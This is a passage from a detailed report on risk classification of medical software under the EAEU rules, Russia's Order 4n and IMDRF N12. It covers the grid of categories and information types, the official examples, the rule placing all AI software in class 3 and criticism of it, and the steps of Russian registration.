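The mole program drops because the doctor needs the biopsy before deciding on treatment, and the rash program drops because no action is needed the same day. N12 counts both fully as diagnosis. The septic shock program rises because a list of options counts as incomplete information, which is the second type, whereas N12 puts such a list at the lowest level.

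For the septic shock program, the new axis seems an improvement. A doctor with a dying patient will use the list within minutes, and the lowest level of influence understates that. The mole case is harder to judge. The declared workflow includes a biopsy as a check, but only after a "malignant" answer. The biopsy catches a false "malignant", which makes a lower class reasonable, but a false "harmless" may mean that nobody does a biopsy.

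The two axes also overlap. Scheduled care can by definition wait, while information of the first type requires someone to act at once. A program that meets only the first criterion for category C, scheduled care, can therefore hardly ever supply first-type information, so the bottom left cell is nearly empty for such programs. Software for long-term or non-invasive care that sometimes raises an alarm might fall in that cell. But an alarm about a threat to life may justify putting the program in category A, which would make it class 3 if the information was complete and 2b if it was not.

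### Who may use the software

In N12, the user is part of the classification, since lay users without specialist support can raise the category. The EAEU reversed this. The category comes first, and paragraph 47 then limits who may use the product:

| Category | Permitted users |
|---|---|
| A and B | Only medical workers who have had the necessary training in the software |
| C | Medical workers, and also patients or other people who follow a medical worker's directions or are under a medical worker's control |

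RegDesk reports a similar limit in the Russian amendment of 2020 and says it is meant to ensure that users interpret the information correctly in emergencies or when important decisions depend on it.

The blood-thinner calculator for patients at home can move up to the critical state under N12. Under the EAEU rules, patients may not use it at all if it belongs in category B, so the manufacturer would have to show that it belongs in category C, for instance because it supports long-term care that a doctor directs.

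In the table, category C never leads to a class above 2a, so software that patients may use themselves cannot be in 2b or 3 unless it uses artificial intelligence. An app with a medical purpose that people download and use with no medical worker involved does not fit any category, even if it is for something as mild as hay fever. N12 does cover such an app and places it in the non-serious state.

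The restriction protects patients from software they may not understand, but it also takes away a tool that might be better than nothing, for example for someone who lives far from a clinic. As a classification rule, it has one clear advantage over N12's approach, because a manufacturer cannot put a dangerous product in untrained hands just by accepting a higher class. However, paragraph 47 is a rule about conduct in a document about classification, which sets no penalty for breaking it.

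### When more than one cell applies

Under paragraph 49, a program that can produce different types of information, or can be used in different categories of conditions, takes the class with the greatest potential risk. N12 includes the same principle for software with several uses.

A program that reads heart traces might give second-type information both in an ambulance, which is category A, and at a yearly check-up, which is category C. The ambulance use would put it in class 2b and the check-up use in class 1. The higher class applies everywhere, so even a clinic that only does check-ups buys a 2b product.

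It is less simple when the gravest situation and the most decisive information belong to different functions. Suppose that a hospital program has two:

1. In emergency care, it displays background information that calls for no immediate action. This is category A with the third type, so class 2a.
2. In long-term care, it gives complete information on which a nurse should act at once, though no life is at stake. This is category C with the first type, also class 2a.

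If the developer works out a class for each function and takes the higher, the program is class 2a. Taking the highest category and the highest type separately gives category A with the first type, which is class 3. The wording of paragraph 49 somewhat favours the first method, because it requires the *class* to correspond to the greatest risk, and no function of this program supplies first-type information in an emergency. But the paragraph also refers to a "combination" of types and categories, and an examiner who suspects that staff will use the second function in the emergency department could argue for class 3.

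### Order 4n and the EAEU rules side by side

With both texts in force, a developer no longer has an obvious reason to choose one registration route over the other to get a lower class. According to BRACE Law Firm's March 2026 account, Order 4n has the same four classes, three categories and three types of information as the EAEU rules. Under both, the class does not depend on any device that the software works with, and software that uses artificial intelligence falls into class 3.

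The two texts share the same inconsistent wording. Category A is for the diagnosis "and/or" treatment of high-risk diseases, category B for diagnosis "and" treatment, and category C for diagnosis "or" treatment. Under a literal reading, a program that only diagnoses a moderate-risk disease would not meet the third criterion for category B, because it does not treat anything. The difference seems to serve no purpose and is most likely a mistake in the Russian order of 2020 that the Commission copied three years later.

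The EAEU criterion for category A expressly covers software that helps to determine *whether* a patient needs surgery or complex therapy, while BRACE Law Firm's summary of the Russian criterion mentions only software for surgery or complex therapy. The Russian order itself may not differ from the EAEU criterion on this point. If it does, the difference would matter for the cataract program, which helps to choose patients for an operation but has no role once the operation begins.

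## How a product is placed in the grid

Developers need to know the class early. Gusev, Morozov and colleagues advise them to settle it at the start of their preparations, because the documents and the clinical trials depend on it. The EAEU rules lead the manufacturer of an ordinary device to a class through more than fifty yes-or-no questions, and the manufacturer of a laboratory test through five. They contain no such questionnaire for software, but a developer can put the provisions into a workable order:

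1. Check that the program is a medical device in its own right. If it is, and it uses artificial intelligence, it is in class 3 and the other steps do not matter.
2. Read the intended purpose in the specifications and instructions, and list every use: which patients, in what setting, who uses the program and what it tells them.
3. Find the category for each use. If the criteria point to different categories, take the gravest.
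4. Find the type of information for each use.
5. Look up the cell for each use.
6. Give the product the highest class that any of its uses received.

In Russia, the first step relies on a letter that Roszdravnadzor issued in February 2020. According to BRACE Law Firm, the letter sets four conditions. The product must be a computer program or a module of one, not be an integral part of another device, be intended by its manufacturer for healthcare, and interpret data in a way that affects clinical decisions. Under the letter, calculating with a set formula, converting units, drawing graphs, displaying a device's readings and signalling deviations do not count as interpretation.

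This removes some products before they reach the grid. The IMDRF puts software that stores blood pressure readings for later review in category I, along with software that sends a ventilator's carbon dioxide readings to a central database. Neither interprets anything, so neither would need a class in Russia. The same may be true of an insulin calculator for people with diabetes, which the IMDRF puts in category II. It works out a dose from carbohydrate intake, blood sugar and expected physical activity. A wrong dose can kill, but the calculator seems to fail the letter's test if it uses a set formula.

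### A worked example

One of the letter's examples is a program that estimates the risk of colorectal cancer. According to BRACE Law Firm, it takes data from medical staff and diagnostic equipment, and doctors of various specialties use it at first or follow-up appointments when drawing up prevention plans for high-risk patients. It therefore has a single use, in a non-urgent setting.

The product could fit category C, because prevention is scheduled care, or category A, because cancer presumably poses a high individual risk. Under step 3, it goes in category A. A risk estimate is both incomplete and non-urgent, so it fits both the second and third types of information. The second is the cautious choice, and in category A it gives class 2b.

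Annex 4 of the EAEU rules lists eight products with their classes, and the Eurasian Economic Commission puts almost the same program in 2b. Only two cells lead to 2b, category A with the second type of information and category B with the first. Information of the first type calls for immediate action, which a prevention plan does not, so the Commission must have had category A and the second type in mind. If so, the example settles two points that the definitions leave open: a grave disease puts a program in category A even in a calm setting, and information that is both incomplete and non-urgent belongs to the second type.

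### The eight official examples

The Commission gives no reasons in Annex 4 and names no cells, so the third column of this table is inference. The last column shows the closest example in N12 and the cell the IMDRF cites for it. All the classes are for software without artificial intelligence.

| Product | Class | Most likely cell | Closest example in N12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring of elderly patients with several chronic diseases | 1 | C, second type | I (serious, informs) |
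| Drafting an individual rehabilitation program | 1 | C, second or third type | No exact match |
| Helping doctors diagnose arrhythmias | 2a | B, second type | II (serious, drives) |
| 3D model of the lungs for planning a procedure | 2a | B, second type; perhaps A, third type | II (serious, drives) |
| Radiotherapy planning | 2b | A, second type | III (critical, drives) |
| Estimating the risk of colorectal cancer | 2b | A, second type | III (critical, drives) |
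| Telling two kinds of stroke apart | 3 | A, first type | IV (critical, treats or diagnoses) |
| Diagnosing tuberculous or viral meningitis in children | 3 | A, first type | IV (critical, treats or diagnoses) |

The two class 3 products must belong in the same cell, because only one cell gives class 3. Yet their descriptions are surprisingly modest. The stroke program offers "decision support", and the meningitis program analyses the fluid around a child's brain and spinal cord "to assist the physician". The Commission describes the arrhythmia program in almost the same words but puts it two classes lower. A company therefore cannot rely on the word "assist" to place its product in the second type. The placement probably depends more on whether the result is enough for the next decision and whether that decision can wait. A child with suspected meningitis may need treatment within hours,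 while a doctor can often repeat a heart trace.

Radiotherapy planning is also fairly clear. Radiotherapy probably counts as "complex therapy", and cancer is a grave disease in any case, so the program belongs in category A. Specialists check the plan before anyone treats the patient, so it is information of the second type, which puts the program in class 2b. Category B with the first type also leads to 2b, but the first type requires immediate action, and treatment can normally wait for the specialists' check.

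The lung model is the hardest to place. Doctors use it to position catheters in the airways and lung tissue, or to put markers into soft lung tissue. Category A includes software for deciding whether a patient needs surgery and software for use during surgery. The criterion does not mention planning, which comes between the decision and the surgery. If planning falls outside the criterion, the program is probably in category B with the second type of information. This would suit at least the catheters, which can go in through the airways without surgery.

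But the Commission describes the purpose as planning "surgical techniques". If that is enough for category A, the program can only be in class 2a if its information is of the third type. A doctor needs more than a 3D picture to place a marker in a lung, so the information would be incomplete and non-urgent, as in the cancer example, where the Commission did not choose the third type. The main reason to prefer the category B reading is that it avoids this contradiction.

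Two of the example programs deal with arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. The one that helps doctors diagnose them is in class 2a. The monitoring program, which is in class 1, also detects signs of them and alerts whoever monitors or cares for the patient. Three cells lead to class 1: category B with the third type, and category C with the second or third. An alert prompts someone to check on the patient, so it hardly fits the third type, which leaves category C with the second. Category C also fits the likely users, because it is the only category that allows anyone other than trained medical workers, and the people caring for an elderly patient at home are often relatives.

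The example also supports reading category B's care "without surgery" as a middle level between surgery and non-invasive care. On a literal reading, remote monitoring would meet that criterion and be in 2a. (In Russia, the monitoring program is also close to the edge of the grid. Merely signalling deviations is not interpretation under Roszdravnadzor's letter, so its status as a medical device probably depends on its ability to recognise arrhythmias.)

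The Commission does not say which illness the rehabilitation program is for. Recovery usually involves scheduled or long-term care, so category C fits, and the class is then the same whether the information is of the second or third type. But rehabilitation often combines exercise, medicines and psychological help, which could count as complex therapy and put the program in category A. Since no cell in category A leads to class 1, the Commission apparently uses "complex therapy" in a narrower sense.

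### Comparison with the examples in N12

Seven of the eight products have a close match in N12, and none of the seven has changed level. The closest example to the eighth, the rehabilitation program, is software that sends a cardiac patient's heart rate and walking speed to a server, where a professional monitors them. The IMDRF puts that software in category I, but the software only collects data. The rehabilitation program drafts a plan, which arguably aids treatment, and that would put it in category II in a serious situation. The program may therefore be one step lower than it would be under N12, depending on the illness.

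The Commission changed some details. The IMDRF's monitoring program also checks for signs of respiratory infection, and its meningitis program diagnoses the disease, whereas the EAEU version helps a doctor do so. Since the levels stayed the same, the Commission probably adopted them along with the products rather than working out each class from its new definitions. Stolbov's 2019 comparison of the same N12 examples can't be used to check this, because it used the EAEU's earlier rules.

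The seven matches are therefore weak evidence that the two schemes agree in general. Annex 4 leaves out several N12 examples on which the schemes probably differ, such as the program that assesses moles, which is probably one step lower in the grid if a biopsy follows.

Risk scores are another case. The IMDRF has three examples of software that predicts a person's risk of a disease:

- colorectal cancer in a high-risk population: category III
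- stroke or heart disease: category II
- migraine in healthy people: category I.

The Commission kept only the first. A program that calculates a score for stroke would probably rise one step in the grid. The IMDRF puts it in category II partly because treatment is not normally urgent, but in the grid a high individual risk is enough for category A. If cancer poses such a risk, stroke presumably does too. With information of the second type, the program would then be in class 2b.

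Software that treats people directly may instead be placed lower. The IMDRF puts a program that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, in category III, because it treats a condition in a serious situation. The grid has no obvious place for this program, because the information axis depends on how the software's results affect a medical decision, and here the result is a sound for the patient. The third type of information is the closest, since nothing calls for immediate action, and it gives class 1 in both category B and category C. The program would then be two steps lower than in N12. If it interprets no data, it might not count as a medical device under Roszdravnadzor's letter.

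Class 1 is arguably about right for such sounds, since they rarely hurt anyone. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because much of the software that could do serious harm by treating people directly does so by controlling a machine, such as an infusion pump, and is then part of that machine.

### When better information lowers the class

The rule that complete but non-urgent information belongs to the third type can, oddly, put a program that replaces a biopsy in a lower class than one that requires a biopsy. Suppose one company sells a program that assesses moles and tells doctors to confirm its answer with a biopsy. The information is incomplete, so it is of the second type, which in category A gives class 2b. A competitor declares that its program is good enough to make the biopsy unnecessary. This program's information is complete, and if the doctor can safely wait a few days before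 removing the mole, it calls for no immediate action. Read literally, the rule assigns this information to the third type, which puts the competitor's program in class 2a.

The program that doctors rely on more would therefore get the lower class. N12 does the opposite, putting the program that makes the diagnosis in category IV and a program that only supplements the doctor's other information in category III.

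An examiner could avoid this result by reading the first type more broadly. The Commission defines it as information that shows the need for "immediate and timely action", and "timely" might cover action within days or weeks, like the phrase "immediate or near-term" in N12. The competitor's program would then be in class 3. But the wording is immediate *and* timely, and the definition of the third type refers only to immediate action. None of the eight official examples clearly involves complete information about a grave but slow disease, so the annex does not show which reading is correct.

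### Urgency on both axes

Urgency can raise a product's position on both axes. For example, a program that grades allergic reactions might have two versions. One helps a doctor choose a medicine for a mild, recurring rash at a planned appointment. If its answer is complete, this version is in category C with the third type, which gives class 1. The other version tells an ambulance crew whether a patient needs adrenaline now. It is in category A with the first type, which gives class 3. If urgency affected only the category, the ambulance version would be in category A with the third type, which gives class 2a.

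Counting urgency twice may still be reasonable. A hurried user is less likely to notice an error, and the error is also likely to do more harm, because nobody can correct it before the patient gets worse.

The drawback is that software for slow diseases can hardly ever reach class 3 through the grid, however deadly the disease, unless examiners read "timely" broadly. Both class 3 products in Annex 4 are for acute illness. Registration figures also suggest that few products reach class 3 without artificial intelligence. *Формирование рынка программных медицинских изделий в Российской Федерации в 2007–2024 гг* (Gusev, Artemova and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Russia's market for medical software has developed, reports 157 software registrations up to July 2024. Half were in class 2a, 18% in class 1, 17% in 2b and 15% in class 3. Most of the class 3 products used artificial intelligence,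 so at most about eleven of the 157 reached that class without it. These figures are only a rough guide to how the grid works, because at least a third of the registrations date from before Russia adopted it.

### Changing the declared purpose

A manufacturer can sometimes lower a program's class by declaring a different purpose, without changing the code. The Commission's stroke example is for use in intensive care units and vascular centres, "including emergency care". Suppose the manufacturer instead declares that the program is for reviewing old scans weeks after the stroke, when doctors are planning how to prevent another one. Stroke probably still counts as a high individual risk, so the program stays in category A. But nobody has to act at once, so the information is no longer of the first type. The class falls from 3 to 2b, or to 2a if the information is complete.

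This is defensible if hospitals respect the new purpose, because a wrong answer about an old scan cannot lead a doctor to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who is currently bleeding. But an emergency department might buy this version because it is cheaper or easier to get, and use it for urgent cases anyway.

The rules give some protection against a declared purpose that differs from the real one. The Commission expects the manufacturer to base the declared purpose on the properties of the device, so an examiner could question a program that claims to be for non-urgent review but sends an alarm to the duty doctor within seconds. Clinical trials are another check, and Gusev, Morozov and colleagues note that a product fails if the trials show that it does not match its declared indications. However, such a trial can only show that the program works for its declared purpose, and a program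 used in emergencies may easily pass a test on old scans.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether undeclared uses can affect the class. The criteria for the three categories refer to what the software is intended for, which suggests that the manufacturer's declared uses decide the class. But the highest-class rule applies when a combination of categories or types of information "is possible", and an examiner could argue that emergency use of the stroke program is possible whatever the instructions say. Hospitals can misuse almost any program, so if this argument were generally accepted, the declared purpose would matter much less. The more sensible reading is that "possible" refers to the uses the declared purpose allows.

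### Non-invasive care for a grave illness

Non-invasive care is a criterion for category C, but it can also keep a dying patient alive. For example, a tight-fitting mask can support the breathing of someone whose lungs are failing, without a tube in the throat. Software that helps a doctor choose the pressure for the mask meets a criterion for category C because the method is non-invasive, and one for category A because the patient needs emergency care. Category A prevails because a single grave criterion is enough for a high category. The loose drafting works well here, since the manufacturer can't lower the category by pointing out that the method is gentle.

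The right class is less clear when the illness is grave but stable. The elderly patients in the Commission's monitoring example have several chronic diseases, and some may well be at high individual risk. Yet the program is in class 1, which rules out category A. One explanation is that the relevant criterion covers only software for diagnosis or treatment, and monitoring is neither. But the program that estimates a person's risk of colorectal cancer must be in category A to be in 2b, and estimating risk is not strictly diagnosis or treatment either. If a developer's software monitors people with severe heart failure at home, the developer could therefore cite the official monitoring example in favour of class 1, and an examiner could cite the official cancer example in favour of 2b.

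## 2020 to 2026: why software with artificial intelligence is always class 3

Paragraph 45 of the EAEU rules puts all software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in class 3, and paragraph 44 leaves such software out of the grid. If the program that monitors people with heart failure uses AI, its developer and the examiner therefore have no reason to dispute its class.

Russia put all AI software in class 3 before the EAEU did. By early 2021, Gusev, Morozov and colleagues had written that Order 4n required this. The EAEU adopted the same rule when it rewrote its classification rules in 2023. Until the new version took effect, a neural network that measured tumours on CT images was in class 3 under Russia's national procedure but in class 2b, the same class as the CT scanner, under the EAEU procedure.

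### What counts as artificial intelligence

The Eurasian Economic Commission defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions "without a predetermined algorithm". The set includes software, and the definition mentions machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Technologies based on AI are called "AI technologies", and the Commission's examples include computer vision (the analysis of images), software that handles written or spoken language, and "intelligent decision support". The list is open-ended because its last item is "other promising areas".

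A neural network that finds tumours on scans clearly falls under this definition, since it combines machine learning with computer vision.

A program that follows a fixed set of rules probably does not count as software with artificial intelligence. Suppose doctors write down twenty rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and a programmer turns them into code. The program follows a predetermined algorithm and learns nothing. Its status is uncertain because the words "intelligent decision support" could describe almost any program that advises a doctor. However, a footnote to all six of the Commission's examples in classes 1 to 2b excludes software that uses AI, and one of the six is decision support software for colorectal cancer risk. Some decision support must therefore fall outside the definition.

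Logistic regression is the hardest case when deciding whether software uses artificial intelligence. This statistical method weights each fact about a patient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A computer finds the weights by fitting them to the records of past patients, so many textbooks treat the method as machine learning. Once the weights are fixed, though, the score comes from a formula that a person could work out by hand.

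A logistic regression score for colorectal cancer could end up in any of three places:

- If it only calculates with a set formula, it may not be a medical device at all under Roszdravnadzor's 2020 letter.
- If it interprets data but is not AI, it is in class 2b, like the Commission's example.
- If it is machine learning, it is in class 3.

The middle answer seems the most sensible, because conventional statistics is an obvious way to estimate a risk and the Commission evidently expected some risk estimates to work without AI. But the definition doesn't settle the question, and the third answer becomes more likely if a company advertises its score as "AI-powered".

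The definition is a problem because it depends partly on where a program's rules came from. A machine learning method can produce a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. A group of doctors might write the same tree from experience. The two programs would behave identically for every patient, yet an examiner could put the first in class 3 and the second in class 1.

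Paragraph 45 covers software "using" AI but sets no minimum for how much of the program must be AI. If a radiotherapy planning system lets doctors dictate notes, it uses speech recognition, which is one of the Commission's examples of AI. On a literal reading, the whole system moves from class 2b to class 3, even though a misheard note might not affect the radiation plan. Roszdravnadzor's letter allows a module of a program to be a separate device, so a developer might keep the rest of the system in class 2b by separating out the AI function.

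AI tools that write code are a newer complication. Gusev, Morozov and colleagues describe the Russian rule as covering software "created with" AI technologies. Taken literally, that would include a program of twenty fixed rules written by an AI coding tool. The EAEU wording fits the purpose better, because such a program does not use AI when it runs.

The rule does not cover software inside a hardware device, because paragraph 45 belongs to the part of the EAEU rules on software as a medical device, and the part on ordinary devices does not mention AI. A neural network built into an ultrasound scanner could therefore share the scanner's class, 2a, while the same network sold as a separate program would be class 3.

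### The effect on the nine cells

The AI rule leaves one cell of the grid unchanged, raises two cells by one class, three by two classes and three by three classes:

| | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 3 (no change) | 2b to 3 (up one) | 2a to 3 (up two) |
| Category B | 2b to 3 (up one) | 2a to 3 (up two) | 1 to 3 (up three) |
| Category C | 2a to 3 (up two) | 1 to 3 (up three) | 1 to 3 (up three) |

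One of the Commission's examples is software that helps doctors diagnose arrhythmias. One company could program the criteria that cardiologists use, such as how much the gaps between heartbeats vary. A competitor could train a neural network on a million heart traces. Both products would help doctors make the same decision, but the first would be in class 2a and the second in class 3, alongside the program that tells two kinds of stroke apart in an emergency. The program that monitors elderly patients would go from class 1 to class 3.

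The AI rule raises the class most in the mildest cells, which is hard to justify as an estimate of risk. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each class stands for ten times as much expected harm as the class below. The rule would imply that AI multiplies expected harm by a thousand in the three mildest cells and does not change it in the most serious one. If AI software simply made more errors than other software, it should raise the risk by a similar factor in every cell, so each cell would move up by the same number of classes until it reached class 3. With an increase of one class, the AI version of the arrhythmia program would be in 2b and the AI version of the monitoring program in 2a.

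The rule makes more sense as a precaution. Neither axis of the grid covers how likely the output is to be wrong, and a regulator may be unable to judge this well for a new technology. Examining every such product closely is one way to deal with that. The precaution was easier to defend in early 2021, when Russia had registered three AI products, than in October 2026, when RIA Novosti reported a total of 60.

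A uniform class also stops manufacturers from lowering the class by rewording the intended purpose. A stroke program that uses AI is in class 3 even if its manufacturer says it only reviews old scans. But this also removes a reason to claim a modest purpose, since a company that faces class 3 anyway may as well declare a more ambitious one if its trials can support it. Manufacturers of borderline products are instead tempted to call them formulas rather than AI.

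Who may use an AI program still depends on its category. If the monitoring program for elderly patients belongs in category C, relatives may use an AI version under a medical worker's direction.

### The reasons offered for the rule

The Commission's decision gives no reason for paragraph 45. *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* (Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2022) offers three: the workings of AI software are hard to interpret, the software may be biased when doctors use it on a population unlike the one it learned from, and it may contain neural networks that continue to learn. Zinchenko and colleagues work at a Moscow city centre for diagnostics and telemedicine that tests AI products on the city's medical images.

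These reasons support the rule better for some products than for others. Many programs have a frozen model, which the manufacturer trains and then supplies unchanged to every hospital until the next release.

Neural networks are hard to interpret, even when frozen. A doctor who sees a coloured patch on a chest X-ray may not know whether the network reacted to a tumour or to a skin fold. This makes errors harder to catch, which is a reason to put even frozen networks in class 3. But the reason does not apply to everything that might count as AI. Anyone can read the weights in a logistic regression, and a small decision tree can be easier to follow than conventional software with thousands of lines of code.

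**Bias on new populations** also affects frozen models, perhaps even more than models that adapt. A network trained on images from new scanners in a large city may do worse in a rural hospital with old ones, and it will stay worse until the manufacturer releases a new version. Conventional software can have the same problem. For example, a risk formula based on patients in one country can mislead doctors in another. But a neural network may rely on details that nobody knew it was using, such as the typical brightness of one scanner's images, so it is harder to predict where it will fail.

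If a program keeps learning after registration, the version used on patients may differ from the version the experts tested. This is a strong reason for close supervision, but it does not apply to frozen models, and the rule covers all AI software. Zinchenko and colleagues write only that AI software *may* include networks that keep learning.

The Moscow centre's tests give some idea of how AI products perform after release. The team ran more than 550 tests, 60% of them on CT, 28% on X-ray or photofluorography (a kind of chest X-ray used for screening) and 12% on mammography. In each test, medical experts checked a sample of processed studies for technical flaws. The programme allowed flaws in at most 10% of the studies, but the average between September and November 2021 was 13%.

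The most common flaws were a missing interpretation of the findings (28% of flaws) and marks outside the organ the program was supposed to examine (26%). The team rated both as critical, meaning they made the intended use practically impossible or unacceptable. One program analysed a side view of the chest although it was designed only for frontal views. Flaws became less common in later tests as the developers improved their algorithms.

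These results support checking AI products after release more strongly than they support putting all of them in class 3. This part of the work tested for technical flaws and did not count missed diagnoses. Conventional imaging software can also process the wrong view or produce no result, and the tests included none for comparison. The improvement came from new versions that developers made deliberately, which is how a frozen model normally changes.

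So two of the three reasons still apply to frozen models, but neither justifies ignoring the clinical situation. A program that misjudges the progress of a mild rash is less dangerous than an equally opaque one that misjudges a stroke.

### The objection of September 2026

Anastasia Levchenko, who heads medical device registration at the Russian prosthetics maker Motorica, criticised the rule at the OpenBio 2026 technology forum. Levchenko mainly objected that it replaces risk analysis with a technological term, the trade news site ComNews reported on 28 September. A system that advises a doctor, who stays in control, gets the same class as one that acts autonomously in a critical situation. Levchenko also said that many technologies can count as AI, and not all of them act on their own, change after release or prescribe treatment.

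According to Levchenko, class 3 makes development and registration more expensive and slows updates. A small company or a hospital may then decide that a narrow product is not worth making, and patients get useful tools later. Maria Galyamova, who heads the infrastructure centre of Healthnet, a Russian programme for medical technology, agreed that the classification comes from the regulator's fear of the words "artificial intelligence".

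Levchenko proposed a model with two levels:

1. **A base class from clinical risk.** It would depend on the product's purpose, the clinical context, the role of the result in the doctor's final decision and the severity of the possible harm. Class 3 would be for programs that play a decisive role and can cause irreparable harm.
2. **Added requirements for AI.** These would take account of how autonomous the program is, whether the model can change, how good and how representative the data are, systematic errors, and the uncertainty of the results. They would also cover version control and monitoring for drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change.

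The first level would need little new law, because the grid already covers most of it. If the Commission deleted paragraph 45 and the exception in paragraph 44, the AI version of the arrhythmia program would go back to class 2a. The second level would need new rules, and these would address two of the three reasons from Moscow. Requirements for representative data deal with bias on new populations, and version control and drift monitoring deal with models that change. The rules don't cover interpretability, although it is one of the two reasons that still apply to frozen models. A requirement to report uncertainty would help a doctor decide when to doubt a result, but would not show what the result was based on.

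The proposal also depends on who checks the added requirements. If an AI program returned to class 1 and nobody outside the company examined its training data, the second level would rely on the manufacturer's word. That would be worse than keeping the program in class 3, which at least guarantees close examination. If experts examined the data regardless of the base class, some of the savings Levchenko wants would disappear.

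Motorica would gain from a lower class for any AI software it sells separately, though software built into a prosthetic hand is presumably outside the rule already. This interest does not weaken the argument about risk, which anyone can check by comparing the two arrhythmia programs. It matters more for the claims about cost and delay, because the ComNews report gives no figures for them.

The risk class has not always been developers' main complaint. In a 2021 article, Gusev, Morozov and two colleagues asked for shorter trials, trials on ready-made labelled data, and permission to release new versions by notifying the regulator without repeating the clinical trials. Two of the four worked for a company with a registered AI product, but they did not ask for a lower class. Their changes would have made class 3 less of a burden without requiring the regulator to decide which AI products were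 harmless.

The government has also concentrated on procedure. On 19 August 2020, two days before the software section of Order 4n took effect, it adopted a policy document on regulating AI and robotics. According to an overview of Russian AI law on mednet.ru (2024), the barriers that the document identified in medicine included uncertainty about which AI systems count as medical devices, the lack of a special registration procedure and the slow approval of updates, but not the risk class. In August 2026, a month before Levchenko spoke, the head of Roszdravnadzor, Alla Samoilova, mentioned simplified registration for Russian manufacturers, according to Говорит Москва's *В России зарегистрировали почти 60 медицинских решений с использованием ИИ* ("Russia has registered almost 60 medical solutions using AI").

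As of early December 2026, neither the Health Ministry nor Roszdravnadzor appears to have answered Levchenko publicly, and no draft that would change the AI rule appears to have been published.

### Why the 2026 law on AI changed nothing

Russia adopted its first law on AI, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026, two months before the forum. ComNews reports that the law establishes a risk-based approach to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as the Russian chatbot GigaChat. The law does not cover most medical software, so for that software it does not conflict with the rule that gives every AI program the same class.

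An early draft of the law covered the whole AI market. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the final version covers only models that serve as a basis for creating various other software, have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and can perform a large number of different tasks. A network that only looks for tumours on mammograms fails the first and third conditions however many parameters it has. Levchenko also noted that a narrow medical model can be outside the law and still be in class 3 under the medical rule.

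The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research organisation, noted in its July 2026 review of digital law that the law still does not cover small but potentially high-risk AI systems, such as a bank's system for assessing borrowers or a factory's system for finding defects. In medicine, by contrast, even a small AI program with a low-risk purpose already falls into class 3, the strictest.

Medical software built on a large foundation model would also be in class 3. Russia's first AI law did not amend Order 4n, so a program that uses such a model to suggest diagnoses might have to comply with both. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) describes the law as a framework that later regulations will fill in. Neither its general provisions, which took effect on 1 September 2026, nor its duties for developers, which start on 1 March 2027, assign a medical risk class. The duties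 apply only to developers whose models have "sovereign" or "national" status, which the state grants to models under Russian control that meet its requirements.

The 2020 policy document already called for a risk-based approach to AI, and so did the national AI strategy as amended in February 2024. The AI rule existed alongside both. Officials could argue that the rule is risk-based because they consider AI a risk in itself. A general principle allows that view unless someone amends the specific rule.

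Even a better-targeted Russian law could solve only part of the problem, because Russia cannot change paragraph 45 without a decision by the Eurasian Economic Commission. Levchenko criticized Order 4n, which the Health Ministry could amend, but amending that order alone would help developers of new AI products only until the national route closes at the end of 2027.

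## What each class requires of a developer in Russia

### The test that comes first

A risk class matters only if the program is a medical device. Roszdravnadzor's letter of 13 February 2020 sets out how to decide whether it is. The letter replaced one from December 2015, according to Pepeliaev Group's *New criteria for classifying software as medical devices* (2020).

A program must meet all four of the letter's conditions. The fourth, which is usually the hardest to check, is that the program interprets data, either automatically or with settings that a medical professional chooses, and that the result affects clinical decisions.

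Gusev, Morozov and colleagues explain that the fourth condition exists because staff may rely on medical information that a program has changed or created, and a mistake in it could hurt a patient. A program that only stores data or passes it on "as is" does not carry that risk. The paper cites Stolbov's definition of interpretation as producing clinically significant information that was absent from the original data.

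BRACE Law Firm lists some of the letter's examples. Software that helps a doctor measure the body's structures is a medical device, and so is software for viewing a 3D anatomical model based on CT images. An app that counts steps and calories is not, because its manufacturer intends it for a healthy lifestyle. A program that carries messages, photographs and video between doctor and patient is not a medical device either, because it adds nothing to what the sender put in.

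Some products could be devices or not, depending on what they do. A hospital's archive of medical images is a device if it interprets the images, but not if it only stores and displays them. The exclusion for set formulas is harder to reconcile with the reasoning, because a formula's score was also absent from the original data and may well affect treatment.

Misjudging whether a program is a medical device can have legal consequences. Gusev, Morozov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that selling an unregistered device for more than 100,000 roubles could be a crime even if nobody was hurt. The penalty was three to five years of forced labour, or the same term in prison with a fine of 500,000 to 2 million roubles. BRACE Law Firm warns that developers face a greater risk of liability because legislation does not set out the criteria. Registering every doubtful program also carries a risk, because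 under the government's Decree 1684, which governs national registration, Roszdravnadzor can cancel a registration if its experts conclude that the product is not a medical device.

### One program from documents to decision

The conventional arrhythmia program, which applies cardiologists' written criteria and is in class 2a, passes the test because the letter's examples include software that helps doctors diagnose specific diseases.

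The developer first writes the technical documentation and the user instructions. The technical documentation states the program's purpose, risk class and version numbering, and whether it uses AI. It also describes how the developer has checked the software. Gusev, Morozov and colleagues consider the technical specifications the hardest document to write, because they must set out both the requirements the product must meet and the procedures for checking them.

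An accredited laboratory then compares the program with these documents in technical trials. According to BRACE Law Firm's *State Registration of Medical Devices in Russia* (2026), the laboratory also establishes the risk class, so someone outside the company reviews where the developer placed the program in the grid before Roszdravnadzor does. Decree 1684 lets a developer submit existing evidence alongside these trials or instead of them. A developer who uses a laboratory should check that it is accredited for the kind of testing required. In one case, Roszdravnadzor refused to register a device because the laboratory was not, and a court upheld the refusal.

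Clinical trials come next. For software, they normally use data that hospitals have already collected while diagnosing and treating patients. For example, the hospital could run stored heart traces through the arrhythmia program and compare the results with confirmed diagnoses. The developer chooses a hospital from Roszdravnadzor's list, and the two draw up the trial programme together. Software does not need Roszdravnadzor's permission for a clinical trial, although most other devices do.

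A trial on stored data can measure how often the program is wrong, which is not a factor in the grid. Doctors do not use the program to treat patients in such a trial, so it cannot easily show whether they would notice the errors. This matters because the lower classes in the grid are based partly on the assumption that doctors will catch errors.

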